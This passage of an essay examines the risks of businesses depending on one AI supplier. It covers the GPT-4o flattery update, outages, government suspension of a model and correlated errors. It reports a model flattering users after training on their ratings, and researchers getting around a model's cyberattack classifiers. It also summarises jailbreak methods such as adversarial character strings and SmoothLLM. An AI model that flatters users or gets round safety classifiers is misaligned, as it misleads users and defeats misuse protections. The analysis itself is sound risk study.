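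OpenAI trains such updates partly by having the model write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness and safety. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

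The update's scores on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' approval.

A staged release would have limited the CrowdStrike failure because crashed computers are obvious. Trying GPT-4o on a small group first did not catch its flattery, since testers may enjoy being flattered.

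By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. If ChatGPT's users had had to install the fix themselves, and had done so at the pace Qualys measured for flaws under attack in 2025, about half would still have had the faulty version 18 days later. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

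### What a large maker can afford

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. To stop people using it for cyberattacks, the company added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Few AI companies could afford this effort, which is a good argument for relying on a small number of rich ones.

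Researchers at Amazon still found a way around the safeguards and got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so honest programmers sometimes get a weaker model's answer because other people might misuse the stronger one.

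### Models that nobody can recall

The maker of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute called this a problem after OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. The problem is most serious for misuse, because someone planning a crime with a model has no reason to install a safer version, whereas the owner of a vulnerable computer wants the patch. Partly for this reason, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2023 that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release openly.

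Roetzer's comparison leaves out how the fault would have spread. OpenAI changed GPT-4o without asking users and, as it later admitted, without properly explaining the change. A company running an open-weight model would have got the flattering version only by installing it, and could have restored the old files the same day. Makers of hosted models often let business customers stay on a fixed version, which gives similar protection until the maker retires that version.

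A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't take a downloaded model away from its users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying customers after many complained.

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues compared dependence on one foundation model to dependence on a few makers' processor designs, which exposed most of the world's computers to the Meltdown and Spectre flaws. They argued that open models may make a monoculture less dangerous, because people can alter them deeply and produce models that behave differently. But if a thousand companies download the same model and use it unaltered, they still have a monoculture, and the model's maker cannot repair their copies.

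### Outages

A second supplier helps most against outages. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are unrelated, they will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year.

On 3 September 2026, however, three suppliers had outages on the same morning. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that errors in Claude began at about 13:23 UTC and that Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, followed at 13:30. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT from 14:43 to 15:17. Claude's outage lasted until 16:16, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. For 34 minutes, a customer with accounts at all three companies might have been unable to use any of them. Outages are common,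 but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three services to go down at once.

The cause may have been partly shared. SpaceXAI confirmed that its computing centre in Memphis had failed, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier, and neither Xinhua nor CircleID found confirmation of a link. If there was a link, a customer who kept Grok as a backup for Claude had two models that depended on the same site.

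OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's failure to a routing error, although the timing, more than an hour after Claude and Grok failed, would also fit a rush of users from those two. Overload is a danger if many companies have the same backup, because they will all turn to it at once. One supplier's outage could then become a cascade failure.

### Losing access to a model

Governments can also make a model unavailable without notice. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government sent Anthropic an order about the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. The order required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

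The software developer Simon Willison had a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. It received a normal reply at 6:57 pm Pacific time and an error at 6:59, just over four and a half hours after the order (Willison 2026). The error message recommended Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover, so customers needed a second model but could stay with the same company.

Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Few customers could have come to depend on the model in three days, so withdrawing it probably did much less harm than withdrawing one they had used for a year.

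Customers who looked elsewhere for an equally new model might have had trouble finding one. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. One government's decision can therefore make two American suppliers fail at the same time, however different their models are. A foreign supplier or a downloaded open-weight model would protect against that.

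In *The case for keeping your AI options open*, Dunham (2026) reports that Michael Pelosi, an executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere, cited the suspension as a warning to companies that rely on one provider. Cohere sells models to businesses, so it gains if they add a supplier.

Suppliers also cut off customers who join a competitor. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a programming tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Windsurf looked for other hosts that could supply Claude, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount.

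OpenAI gave Cursor, another programming tool, much more notice. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August 2026, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor already offered a replacement, Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceXAI.

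Some large customers have acted before a supplier forced them to. Meta and Microsoft, which both build their own models, want their employees to stop using Claude (Hale, 2026, *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*). An in-house model is less likely to become unavailable because of a dispute between companies, but it is still a single point of failure if employees have no other model.

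### Errors that a second model may repeat

A backup that takes over only when the main model stops working doesn't protect against wrong answers, because a model can keep running while it gives them. To catch them, a customer has to run both models on the same cases and have somebody settle the disagreements. If each model is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and in half of those both give the same wrong answer, comparing the two will expose half of the main model's errors. Somebody will have to review 10 percent of all cases.

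The fault in the GPT-4o update was confined to one company's product, so anyone who put the same question to a competitor's model had a fair chance of noticing it. Milder flattery was more widespread. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They also found that people rating answers sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Companies that train on such ratings can all end up with the same fault, so a customer who buys from two of them may get it in both products.

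People can detect flattery if they look for it, but a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to write one kind of vulnerability into programs, may go unnoticed in both models. Measured correlations between models suggest that two leading models will often fail on the same cases, so a customer who wants protection from shared errors should test candidates together on its own work before choosing a pair.

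### Leaks and misuse

Each supplier holds a copy of whatever its customer sends. If each has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking the data, and the leaks are independent, using two suppliers raises the chance of a leak to almost 2 percent. A customer can avoid most of this added risk by sending the second supplier nothing until the first one fails. Central safeguards can also increase the amount of data a leak would expose. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it store their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. This helps Anthropic correct the model, but a thief who broke in could take a month of data.

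Misuse is harder to contain. Halvar Flake's argument against diversity applies to a company whose AI assistant can read files or make payments. If two models do this work, an attacker can try to trick either one. An attacker who can overload the main model may be able to force a switch to a backup with weaker safeguards. The company can limit the damage by giving both models access to as little as possible, which is the advice Birman and Schneider gave the Air Force about computers.

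Safeguards on one AI model do little to protect the public if a less guarded model can do the same harm. Anthropic found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the vulnerabilities that had led to the Fable 5 order. Even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could produce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding because it supported the company's case that the order was excessive. If the finding is right, recalling Fable 5 kept very little from attackers, who could have used another model.

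This limits the argument that a few well-guarded models are safer. Strong safeguards on one model protect the public only against things that less guarded models cannot do, so they are most valuable on the most capable models and lose value as others catch up. Anthropic, which has a stake in this debate, wants a common scale for judging how serious a safeguard bypass is and regulation that applies equally to all the leading developers. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and does not ask for fewer developers. Common rules could strengthen the weakest safeguards while leaving customers several models to choose from, but they could not change copies of open-weight models that people already have.

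### The price of a second model

*AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* (TechRadar) and *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) both warn businesses about relying on one supplier. Using two suppliers requires more than paying for a second subscription.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Since OpenAI itself missed a serious change in behaviour, a careful customer would want to run its own tests after each update. A customer with two suppliers that update their models this often would have about ten rounds of testing a year.

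Customers also have to rewrite their instructions. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changes in formatting alone, such as spacing and punctuation, could change one Llama model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Formats that worked well with one model did not reliably work well with another. Today's models are probably less fragile, but a company that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model should expect to repeat some of that work for another.

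The backup model may also be worse at the job. For example, the main model might complete 90 percent of a company's tasks and the backup 80 percent. Each might be unavailable 0.5 percent of the time.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Main model only | 89.6% |
| Backup used only during outages | about 90% |
| Work split equally, each covering for the other | 85% |

On these figures, a backup is worth having if it is cheap to maintain, but an equal split loses the company more than ten times what the backup gains. The split makes sense only if losing everything at once would be much worse than many small failures, or if the two models are about equally good.

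A company can avoid most of these costs by getting the same model from two hosts, because the instructions and most of the tests stay the same. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and any company with enough hardware can run an open-weight model. A second host protects against an outage at the first, but not against an error in the model or an order like the one in June 2026, which made Fable 5 unavailable from every host.

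### Can a maker vary each copy?

Address space layout randomisation varies each copy of a program without changing what the program does. The maker of a neural network can do something similar by reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. But every copy then makes the same mistakes, so a request that tricks one will trick them all. To remove shared mistakes, the variation has to change how the model behaves, so the maker would have to test each version separately and would lose much of the advantage of having one model.

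Varying the requests is cheaper. In 2023, Alexander Robey and colleagues published SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a request, randomly changes some characters in each, and goes by the majority of the resulting answers. They tested it mainly against attacks that add a string of odd-looking characters to a forbidden request. Changing a few characters usually breaks such a string, much as changing a memory address breaks an exploit that depends on it. The method cut the success rate of these attacks to below 1 percent on several models. A deceptive request in plain English should survive much better, because the model can still understand it with a few misspellings.

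Earlier work on image recognition gives another reason for caution. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated several defences that relied on random changes. They designed images that would fool a model on average across many possible changes, so they did not need to know which change the defence would make. A failed attempt to trick a model also often produces only a refusal, rather than a crash that might alert its owner, and the attacker can try again.

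### A 50 percent cap for models

The 2003 report's cap on operating systems would be hard to apply to AI. An office computer usually runs one operating system for years, so a regulator can count machines. But a program can send one request to Claude and the next to Gemini, so the regulator would have to decide whether to count users, requests or important decisions. Many products also don't disclose which model they use.

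A cap on market share would also be a poor remedy for the three dangers. During an outage, the surviving supplier would need enough spare computing power to take on the other half of the work, and a cap would not provide it. The cap would help against shared errors only if the permitted models failed on different cases. It could make leaks and misuse more likely by spreading data and access among more suppliers. It would work best against a sudden fault in one company's model, such as the GPT-4o update, because it would spare half of an industry from that fault.

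European law puts the duty on the customer instead. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to assess the risk of depending too heavily on one technology supplier. They must also have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. The EU's Data Act makes leaving easier by requiring cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor. Geer and his co-authors wanted something similar for Windows users.

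A plan for switching to another AI model is of little use if nobody has tested it. Regulators could require operators of critical services to switch to their backup for one day each year and report what broke. They could also require a day without any AI model. Only this second test would prepare operators for a fault that all the models share.
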